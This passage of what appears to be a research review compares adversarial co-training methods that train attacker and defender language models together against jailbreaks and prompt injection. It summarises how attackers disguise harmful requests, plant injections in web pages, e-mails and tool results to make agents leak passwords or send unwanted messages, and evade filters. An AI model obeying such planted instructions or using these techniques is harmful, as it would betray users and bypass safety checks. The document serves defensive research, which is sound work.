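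*CoER* deals with the same difficulty during co-training. Two large language models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, first attack the untrained defender over several turns. CoER's attacker then learns to imitate every step of their successful attempts, including the early failures and revisions. A tester could start a new attacker in the same way, or train it first on an easier target. As a control, the tester could give an identical attacker the same amount of training against the original, undefended model. If that attacker succeeded and the one trained against the co-trained defender failed, the failure would be much better evidence of robustness.

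## Is it the moving opponent that helps?

A co-trained defender may resist attacks better for any of three reasons. It gets more safety training than the model it started from, it trains on disguised prompts as well as plain ones, and its attacker adapts to whatever it currently gets wrong. Only the third requires an attacker that keeps learning. If the first two account for most of the gain, a developer could write one large set of disguised prompts and train on that instead of using self-play.

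### Self-play against fixed prompts

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a version that trains only the defender, using the same reinforcement learning method on fixed prompts. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both versions include the supervised loss.

| Test | Untrained model | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
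| WildGuardTest, disguised | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, stored attacks | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

Ordinary safety training accounts for more than half of the improvement on most of these tests. It lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 23.7 percentage points, and self-play lowered it by a further 13.3 points, but self-play added nothing on DAN.

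Liu and colleagues report an average advantage of 17.3% for self-play over fixed prompts. This is an average of relative changes across 11 measures, and more than half of it comes from one measure, WildGuardTest's plain harmful requests. The ASR there fell from 0.3% to zero, which counts as a 100% improvement. Without that measure, the average is about 9%.

The results for the other models are similar but weaker. On WildJailbreak, self-play led to a lower ASR than fixed prompts for all five models, by 4.5 to 19.2 points. On HarmBench, it had no advantage for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (16.1%, against 15.9% with fixed prompts) or the standard Llama model (14.4% against 13.7%). On DAN, it helped only the Llama copy with its refusals removed.

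The supervised loss seems to hide some of the benefit of self-play. Without that loss, self-play cut the 14-billion-parameter model's ASR from 51.4% to 27.2% on WildJailbreak and from 12.2% to 4.0% on DAN. The smaller Qwen models also improved on DAN, but the standard Llama model got worse. Few developers would want these versions, though, because the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 36.9% to about 22% under both kinds of training without the supervised loss.

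The comparison also varies the style of the prompts along with whether the attacker learns. The fixed prompts are all plain requests, whereas Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites half of the seeds. Only the self-play defender therefore practised on disguised prompts, and an attacker that rewrote seeds without learning might have helped just as much. The defender with fixed prompts soon reached nearly perfect scores in training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting to static attacks. It could equally mean that the plain requests were too easy for the defender to learn anything more from them.

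### What self-play costs

Without the supervised loss, self-play took 44–48% more time than training on fixed prompts, mostly because of the attacker's rewrites.

The overhead of self-play was smaller with the supervised loss, which adds work to both versions. With this loss, self-play took 15% longer for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 1% less time for Llama. Self-play also has to generate attacks, so the saving for Llama presumably reflects some other difference between the runs, such as the length of the replies.

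A fair comparison would give the defender trained on fixed prompts the same extra time. More passes over plain requests it already handled would probably have helped little, but extra time on a fixed set of disguised prompts might have helped a lot.

### A frozen attacker

Wen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's adaptation. They trained one defender against a frozen attacker, which had been through MAGIC's supervised warm-up but was not trained further. Both this defender and the fully co-trained one were trained on disguised prompts. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, including a version whose attacker learned during the game but had no warm-up.

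| Version | ASR on WildJailbreak | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker | 2.4% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Learning attacker, no warm-up | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

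(For the version with no attacker, the paper's summary gives an ASR of 12.7% and its full results give 2.4%. The higher figure is identical to the frozen attacker's, so it may be a copying error.)

Full co-training produced a higher ASR than training against a frozen attacker, the opposite of what the Self-RedTeam comparison would suggest. But the co-trained defender also refused far fewer harmless requests. Both differences were larger for the Llama model. Its ASR was 2.8% with the frozen attacker and 28.1% with full MAGIC, while the share of disguised harmless requests it answered rose from 68.0% to 95.6%.

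To see whether adaptation improved the defender's judgement or only made it less cautious, we can add the percentage of harmful requests it failed to resist to the percentage of harmless ones it refused. A perfect defender scores 0, and one that ignores the prompt scores 100, whether it always refuses or decides by tossing a coin.

| Version | Qwen, WildJailbreak | Qwen, XSTest | Llama, WildJailbreak | Llama, XSTest |
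|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 52.8 | 16.4 | 56.1 | 23.6 |
| Frozen attacker | 21.1 | 25.8 | 34.8 | 25.6 |
| Learning attacker, no warm-up | 20.4 | 12.7 | 20.1 | 16.4 |
| Full MAGIC | 23.0 | 19.5 | 32.5 | 9.1 |

On WildJailbreak, training with an attacker makes a large difference, but full MAGIC and the version with a frozen attacker have about the same total error. Letting the attacker adapt mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. On XSTest, which uses plain requests, full MAGIC made clearly fewer errors than the frozen-attacker version. These totals also simplify by counting both kinds of error equally. Most people who use a public chatbot ask harmless questions, so its developer might well prefer full MAGIC even where the totals are the same.

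An adaptive attacker could plausibly reduce over-refusal, because it can write more of the harmless prompts that the defender wrongly refuses. A frozen attacker also rewrites harmless seeds, but it can't concentrate on the prompts that get refused.

The version without a warm-up has the lowest total in three of the four columns. Wen and colleagues argue that a strong initial attacker is important, but these totals give that claim little support. This version did have one bad result on Qwen, where its ASR for HarmBench's plain requests was 18.8%, compared with 1.9% for full MAGIC.

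Even the frozen-attacker comparison doesn't hold everything else equal. The learning attacker may have been stronger or weaker than the frozen one at different points in training. The defenders may also have had different amounts of training, because in full MAGIC the attacker and defender take turns, each training for half of the steps. If both versions ran for the same number of steps, the defender facing the frozen attacker had twice as many updates, and the extra training could have made it more cautious.

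Basic training choices can matter more than the opponent. Liu et al. and Wen et al. each trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on WildJailbreak's plain requests, with no attacker and no supervised loss. Liu et al.'s defender had an ASR of 59.4% on the disguised harmful prompts and answered 98.5% of the disguised harmless ones. Wen et al.'s defender had an ASR of 2.4% but answered only 49.6% of the harmless prompts. The teams used different judges, learning algorithms and drift penalties, and only Liu et al.'s defender reasoned privately. Any of these differences might explain part of the gap, which is much larger than the gap between training against a frozen attacker and training against a learning one.

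### Filters trained against a moving attacker

Some developers leave the chatbot unchanged and train a filter to block harmful text, as in DARWIN. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small filter called DuoGuard against a generator that rewrites labelled examples, often in another language. They used preference optimisation to train the generator to favour rewrites that the filter misclassifies. They then added these rewrites to the training data and retrained the filter from scratch.

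The theory is more favourable here than for chatbots. Let $x$ be a seed with the correct label $y$, and $\tilde x$ a rewrite of it. The generator's best reply to the current filter is

$$p(\tilde x\mid x,y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde x\mid x,y)\;\,p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)^{-1/\beta}$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$ is the probability that the filter gives to the correct label, and $\beta$ is the weight of the drift penalty. With $\beta=1$, a rewrite becomes twice as likely, relative to the others, if the filter's confidence in the correct label halves. With $\beta=0.5$, it becomes four times as likely.

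The filter does best when its output matches how often a text comes from a harmful seed. If 30% of the copies of an ambiguous question come from harmful seeds, the filter should give the question a 30% probability of being harmful. It can therefore settle on an intermediate value, whereas a chatbot that must either answer or refuse may keep switching between the two.

Deng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $\beta$, these alternating replies converge to a Nash equilibrium, and that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC have no such guarantee. But the proof assumes that both players can set every probability freely, and the practical algorithm differs from the one in the proof because it keeps old rewrites and adds only those that the filter misclassified.

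The filter has only half a billion parameters. Across six tests in four languages, it beat filters of similar size by more than 20% on average and larger ones by about 10% on F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were harmful. It also ran 4.5 times faster than a leading larger filter. The other filters were trained on different data, so these results don't show how much the moving generator contributed.

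DARWIN, from July 2026, is a better test. During training, its attacker draws on a strategy pool to try up to 20 disguises for each prompt, stopping when one gets past the filter. Qi and colleagues compared the full method with four versions with the same budget and number of examples. Unsafe recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags, averaged here over nine tests.

| What the filter trained on | Unsafe recall |
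|---|---|
| No new training (Qwen3Guard) | 84.7% |
| A fixed dataset written by the final attacker, with 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks from a fixed pool of 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| New attacks from a growing pool that ignores the filter's results | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0% |

The filter missed 10.4% of harmful prompts after training on the fixed dataset and 5.0% after the full method, so adaptation seems to have halved the misses. About half of that gain came from writing new attacks with the same pool of 200 strategies. Even with this fixed pool, the attacker could adapt by choosing disguises that fooled the current filter. The rest of the gain came from changing the pool in response to the filter.

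A stronger attacker can't easily explain the last step. In the full method, the pool grew from 50 strategies to 200, so for most of training the filter faced fewer strategies than with the fixed pool of 200. The pool that grew without using the filter's results did slightly worse than the fixed pool, so growth alone didn't help.

The result was similar on 30 strategies from kinds of attack that none of the filters had trained on. Attacks got past the final DARWIN filter 26% of the time, compared with 38% for the version with the unresponsive growing pool and 49% for one with a fixed pool of 50.

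The main weakness of this evidence is that recall can rise because a filter flags more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. When Qi and colleagues stopped disguising the harmless training prompts, recall went up, but the share of harmless requests that the filter let through on one over-refusal test fell from 80% to 59%. They report only recall for the versions in the table, so some of full DARWIN's advantage over those versions could come from flagging more requests overall. The full method did let through more harmless requests than other developers' filters.

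#### Filter or retrained model?

Qi and colleagues argue that a filter is better than retraining the chatbot because a filter can't damage the chatbot's other abilities and works with any model. They show that their attacker, given up to 60 queries per request, beat the published MAGIC defenders on 97–100% of requests. This is strong evidence against those defenders, but it doesn't favour filters in general, since the same attacker got past two existing filters on more than 99% of HarmBench requests.

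The two approaches also fail in different ways. DARWIN's filter checks only the prompt, so it can't stop a harmful reply to a prompt it lets through, and anyone running a downloaded chatbot can leave the filter out. A retrained chatbot keeps its defences when someone downloads it, until they train it again. A developer could use both, although nobody appears to have measured how much a co-trained filter adds to a co-trained defender.

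### Defences that work inside the model

Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that need no attacking language model. Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the model's internal activations that would make it comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. Circuit breakers train the model to disrupt its internal state when that state begins to lead to harmful output.

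| Method | Llama 8B, WildJailbreak ASR | Llama 8B, DAN ASR | Llama 8B, XSTest answered | Qwen 7B, WildJailbreak ASR | Qwen 7B, DAN ASR | Qwen 7B, XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67.5% | 54.0% | 92.4% | 86.4% | 39.0% | 94.8% |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.2% | 21.3% | 94.8% | 48.4% | 21.7% | 96.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 13.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 22.8% | 0.0% | 55.2% |
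| Circuit breakers | 31.2% | 5.0% | 93.6% | 86.5% | 36.3% | 95.2% |

Latent adversarial training gave the lowest ASRs, but the Llama model trained this way answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless requests. Oddly, it still answered 82.4% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. This gap may reflect the settings in this experiment more than the method itself.

Liu and colleagues call the effect of circuit breakers on Llama modest, which understates it. Circuit breakers beat self-play on DAN and on HarmBench's stored attacks (10.5% against 13.8%), kept over-refusal about the same, and did better on AlpacaEval 2. Self-play did clearly better on WildJailbreak, the source of its training seeds.

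Circuit breakers did almost nothing on Qwen. Liu and colleagues explain that both rival methods depend on details such as which layers to change, while self-play transferred from Llama to Qwen with the same settings. That is a practical advantage, but the other two methods may have been badly tuned for Qwen, so the Qwen results are weak evidence that self-play is the better defence when each method is properly tuned.

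### The missing experiment

No published study of a chatbot defender seems to vary adaptation alone. A researcher could do this by saving every prompt from ordinary co-training runs, then comparing three defenders that start from the same weights:

- The first trains against a live attacker that learns from its replies.
- Another trains on the prompts saved from such a run, in random order.
- The last trains on prompts saved from a run against a different model, in their original order.

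Replaying a run's prompts in their original order to a copy of the defender wouldn't work as a control. The copy would probably make much the same mistakes at the same times, so the prompts would still fit its weaknesses. Shuffling the prompts breaks this match in timing without changing the strength of the attacks, but it also removes the gradual rise in difficulty.

Prompts borrowed from a run against another model preserve that rise in difficulty. The researcher would need to test them on an outside model and choose runs whose prompts were as strong as the live attacker's. If the live attacker produced a better defender than the shuffled prompts did, but no better than the borrowed ones, rising difficulty would be the likely cause of the improvement. If it produced a better defender than either set of prompts, the benefit would come from the attacker adapting to that particular defender.

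For the same number of defender updates, training against a live attacker takes more compute than training on saved prompts, because the attacker has to be updated too. Giving all three defenders the same number of updates would test whether adaptation helps. To test whether it is worth the extra compute, the two defenders that train on saved prompts would need enough additional prompts and updates to use as much compute as the third.

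The researcher should also compare defenders that are equally cautious. One way is to save checkpoints of each defender often, choose the ones that answer, say, 95% of disguised harmless requests, and compare their ASRs. Otherwise the result could be another trade between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, as in MAGIC's ablation. The test attacks should come from outside the training runs, ideally from a new attacker trained against each finished defender.

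Each version would need to be trained several times. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated AdvGRPO, its ASR on WildJailbreak had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much variation, it would take roughly ten runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points, which is about the gap between MAGIC's frozen and learning attackers. Ten more runs to supply the borrowed prompts would bring the total to 40. At Self-RedTeam's typical three hours on four GPUs per run, the training would take about 480 GPU-hours.

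## Does the method carry over to agents and larger models?

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or an e-mail account. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. The user is usually honest, and the attacker is a third party who controls only a web page, a message or a file.

The attacker's planted instruction need not look harmful. Forwarding a document is ordinary if the user requested it but theft if the instruction came from a stranger's web page, so the defender has to work out where the instruction came from. An attack succeeds when the agent takes a particular action, such as typing a password into a form, and a program can often check whether that happened. The defender can't just refuse everything, because an agent that stops work whenever a page looks odd doesn't finish the user's task.

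The reward therefore has to cover the task as well as the attack. The table compares the defender's reward in three co-training methods: ARLAS, from *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025); the method in *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026); and *CoER*.

| Outcome | ARLAS | AgentSafeEvo | CoER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done, attack fails | +1 | +2 | +1 |
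| Task not done, attack fails | −1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task done, attack succeeds | −1 (a leak ends the task) | 0 | −1 |
| Task not done, attack succeeds | −1 | −2 | −1 |

ARLAS gives an agent the same score for failing a task safely as for leaking a password, so an agent that can't finish the task gains nothing by protecting the user. The safety theorem for chat models relied on a refusal that scores higher than an unsafe response, and ARLAS has no equivalent. AgentSafeEvo scores a safe failure the same as finishing the task while also obeying the attacker. Of the three, only CoER scores a safe failure above every successful attack.

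### A population of past attackers

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained their agents in BrowserGym, a collection of web tasks that presents each page as simplified text. They gave the agent invented personal details, including a password. At each of up to five steps, the attacker wrote an injection, the program inserted it at a random line of the page, and the agent chose its next action. An action that contained any of the personal details counted as a leak.

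Both models first imitate successful episodes played by larger models, then go through 15 rounds of reinforcement learning. To prevent cycling, the agent trains against attackers drawn uniformly at random from all rounds so far, while the attacker always faces the latest agent. As a result, the agent trains far more against early attackers than late ones. The first attacker accounts for about 3.3 rounds' worth of the agent's training in total, and the last for a fifteenth of one round.

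The table shows how versions of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, performed on new tasks against the final ARLAS attacker.

| How the agent trained | Leaks | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 55% | 15% | 38% |
| On tasks, with no attacker | 48% | 26% | 59% |
| Frozen attacker that revises its failures | 39% | 34% | 57% |
| Learning attacker, latest version only | 41% | 33% | 55% |
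| Learning attacker, all past versions | 34% | 35% | 56% |

Training against a learning attacker protected the agent no better than training against a frozen one, unless the agent also trained against the attacker's past versions. Even that advantage is uncertain, because another grid in the same paper lists the full method's leak rate as 37% instead of 34%. The test attacker also came from the full method's own training run, so only that agent had trained against earlier versions of it.

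The results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 are worse. Against the final attacker, the trained agent leaked in 17% of episodes and the untrained one in 12%. Wang and colleagues point out that the untrained model was already fairly safe, which explains why training would help only a little, but not why the trained agent leaked more often.

Little of the improvement carried over to AgentDojo, a separate benchmark of tool use under attack. Gemma's ASR there fell from 6.3% to 5.4%, and Qwen's from 1.6% to 1.4%.

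### Does a learning attacker help agents?

AgentSafeEvo expands the attacker's role to writing the whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and what the tools return. The attacker and defender are both copies of Qwen3-8B, and a larger model judges whether the defender stayed safe and did the legitimate part of the task.

An attacker rewarded only for winning can drift towards tasks that the defender always fails, from which the defender learns nothing. Wang, Wen and colleagues therefore give tasks on which the defender's scores vary more weight in both players' updates.

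The ablation comes closer than the chat studies to isolating the effect of a learning attacker, because the frozen attacker also writes new tasks throughout training, so both defenders face new attacks. Agent-SafetyBench and MCP Security Bench test safety, while ALFWorld tests planning with no attacker present.

| Version | ASR, Agent-SafetyBench | ASR, MCP Security Bench | ALFWorld accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
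| Untrained model | 49.1% | 60.4% | 30.3% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| Learning attacker | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% |
| Learning attacker, with weighting | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% |

Safety and planning both improved when the attacker learned, so the defender didn't simply become more cautious. This is some of the best evidence that a learning attacker helps. But learning also made the attacker much stronger, raising its attack success rate against the untrained model from 55.8% to 92.6%. Training against a frozen attacker of that strength might have improved the defender as much, so the result doesn't show that the attacker must adapt to this particular defender.

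The final defender is far from safe, since the final attacker still succeeded on 49.8% of tasks.

#### Co-training followed by imitation

*CoER* reports a much lower figure, but co-training alone did not produce it. The attacker in this test has frozen weights but revises its injections as it watches the agent, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

| Training | ASR | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
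| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Co-training, latest opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Co-training, with past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

In the last stage, the defender imitates two stronger models that completed tasks safely while CoER's attackers tried to mislead them. In a further experiment, an untrained model that imitated demonstrations collected under fixed attacks reached an ASR of 15.0%, lower than with co-training alone. Starting from the co-trained defender alone lowered this to 9.0%, using the co-trained attackers alone to collect the demonstrations lowered it to 6.0%, and doing both lowered it to 0.25%. Co-training seems to be most useful here as preparation for imitation.

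The researchers also froze the finished defender and kept training an attacker against it, which is close to the demanding test that the chat studies lack. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. That is encouraging, but the attacker started from a checkpoint of the same co-training run, and it had little to learn from because it almost never succeeded.

An outside attacker, GPT-5.4, did much better. When it wrote the attacks for the AgentLAB benchmark, the attack success rate was 37.4% for the untrained model, 15.8% after co-training and 14.1% after imitation. Imitation, the final stage, nearly eliminated successful attacks in the main test and helped a great deal on two other benchmarks, but it made almost no difference on AgentLAB.

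Results for Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence, are another reason for caution. In CoER's main test, attacks on its 8-billion-parameter version succeeded 9.7% of the time, but *SecPO* (2026) reports that newer adaptive attacks beat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. The two figures may refer to different versions, and the 8-billion-parameter version completed only 13% of its tasks even without an attack.

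That weakness also makes it hard to tell whether chat training protects agents. *CoER* tested Wen and colleagues' MAGIC defender, which was trained only in conversation, as an agent. Attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time, but the defender completed only 25.5% of tasks when nobody attacked it. Some attacks may have failed because it couldn't use its tools well enough to carry them out. Without results for the same model before MAGIC training, we can't tell whether the training helped.

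### Teams of agents

In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained teams of three cooperating models against evolving attackers. The defenders exchange messages while solving mathematics, science or programming problems. They are agents in the sense that they have separate roles, and the attacks are jailbreaks meant to make the team produce harmful text.

The attackers first learn to imitate about 4,000 examples of rewritten harmful requests. The attackers and defenders then train together. Each defender's reward depends on both its own response and the team's final output, because otherwise an agent could respond badly and still get the full reward when its teammates corrected it. Safety has twice the weight of task performance in the first half of training, and the weights swap in the second half.

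Pan and colleagues compared each defender's reward with its team's average in the same episode and found that this made training steadier. Taken literally, though, their formula gives no training signal when all three defenders fail equally badly.

They tested three kinds of attack: giving one agent a malicious character, corrupting messages between agents, and altering the user's instruction. The last two attacks used 60 mathematics problems. The table gives results for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in a network where every agent can message every other. The contagion rate is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point.

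| Attack | Measure | Untrained | Untrained, with a guard agent | Co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious agent | ASR | 33.7% | 3.0% | 0% |
| | Contagion | 43.1% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Corrupted messages | ASR | 33.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| | Contagion | 67.8% | 47.8% | 45.2% |
| Altered instruction | ASR | 28.3% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| | Contagion | 48.8% | 41.3% | 36.1% |

Co-training clearly beat no defence. Its lead over a guard agent that monitors the messages is less clear, because their attack success rates on the mathematics problems differ by only one problem in each comparison. When the agents worked in a chain and one was malicious, the guard limited contagion to 2.7%, compared with 19.1% for co-training.

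The high contagion rates matter more than the ASRs suggest, because a team with tools may act on an unsafe message, for example by sending an e-mail, before correcting it. A team that only writes text can correct the message before the user sees it. Pan and colleagues state that contagion stayed below 35% in every setting, but their results reach 50.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

They also compared evolving attackers with a fixed pool of attack prompts. Evolving attackers lowered the ASR by 12 percentage points in the malicious-agent test, but only marginally in the other two.

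### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an attacker against the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns everything the agent did, including its private reasoning. The attacker can use this to revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI expects its attacker to find weaknesses before outsiders do, because outsiders can't see the agent's private reasoning.

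In one example, a planted e-mail led the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. The account includes no success rates before or after this training, no model sizes and no measure of how often the new agent fails legitimate tasks. It is also unclear from the account how much the attacker and agent learned together rather than in separate rounds.

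In the July 2026 paper on GPT-Red, the attacker may change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on one class of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many defenders.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the work by Wallace and colleagues, the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that co-trained with GPT-Red. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes a similar sequence as common in industry, with developers running an attacker offline and then training the agent on what it finds. The GPT-5.6 results are therefore evidence that co-training can produce a useful attacker, but they don't show what happens to a large model that co-trains as the defender.

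GPT-5.6's measured robustness depends on the test. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attack is in the user's own message. On harder sets of indirect attacks, it resisted between just over 50% and 89%. These sets included attacks stronger than any in its training data and kinds of task it had not been trained on. Grading errors account for some of those failures.

Most of these tests use GPT-Red's own attacks, which favours a model trained on them. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that people had written for a 2025 contest, except one that was wrongly graded as successful, but those attackers had no chance to adapt to it. The announcement gives no figures for its claim that the training did not increase over-refusal.

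OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 mentions more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search for jailbreaks that work on many requests. A typical Self-RedTeam training run takes about 12 GPU-hours, although on a different type of chip.

### What changes with size?

The main chat experiments, including those of Liu and colleagues, use open models from 2024 with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Within that range, larger defenders often gained more from co-training, but the range is too narrow to predict results for frontier models.

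*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) addresses size more directly, though without co-training. It relates jailbreak success to the gap between the attacker's score $a$ and the target's score $t$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If an attacker scores 50% and its target scores 80%, the gap $\delta$ between them is −1.39. For each target, the study models the log-odds of a successful attack as a straight line that rises with $\delta$. In strict self-play the gap is zero at every size, because both players are the same model. If the relationship held during co-training, making that model larger wouldn't by itself favour either side, but a small attacker would struggle against a much larger defender.

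But training can make an attacker more skilled even if it remains less capable overall than its target. AgentSafeEvo's 8-billion-parameter attacker trained only against a defender of its own size, yet its ASR rose from 43.7% to 80.7% against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and from 12.3% to 22.5% against GPT-5. So attacks learned on a small model can transfer to larger ones. These experiments leave open whether training against a small attacker protects a large model.

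The balance between the players also varies among models of similar size. In chat, the defender tends to win quickly, so Bullwinkel and colleagues give their attacker a head start. But in ARLAS, the attacker grew more successful during training against the Gemma agent from the same training round, and AgentSafeEvo's final attacker still won about half the time. One likely reason is that an agent can't protect itself by refusing and must keep reading text that the attacker controls.

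Wallace and colleagues provide the main evidence from frontier models. Their attacker started from GPT-5.5 and kept improving against strong defenders, so co-training can produce a capable attacker at that scale. But they varied the models, tasks and computing power together, so their results can't show how model size alone affects the balance between attacker and defender.
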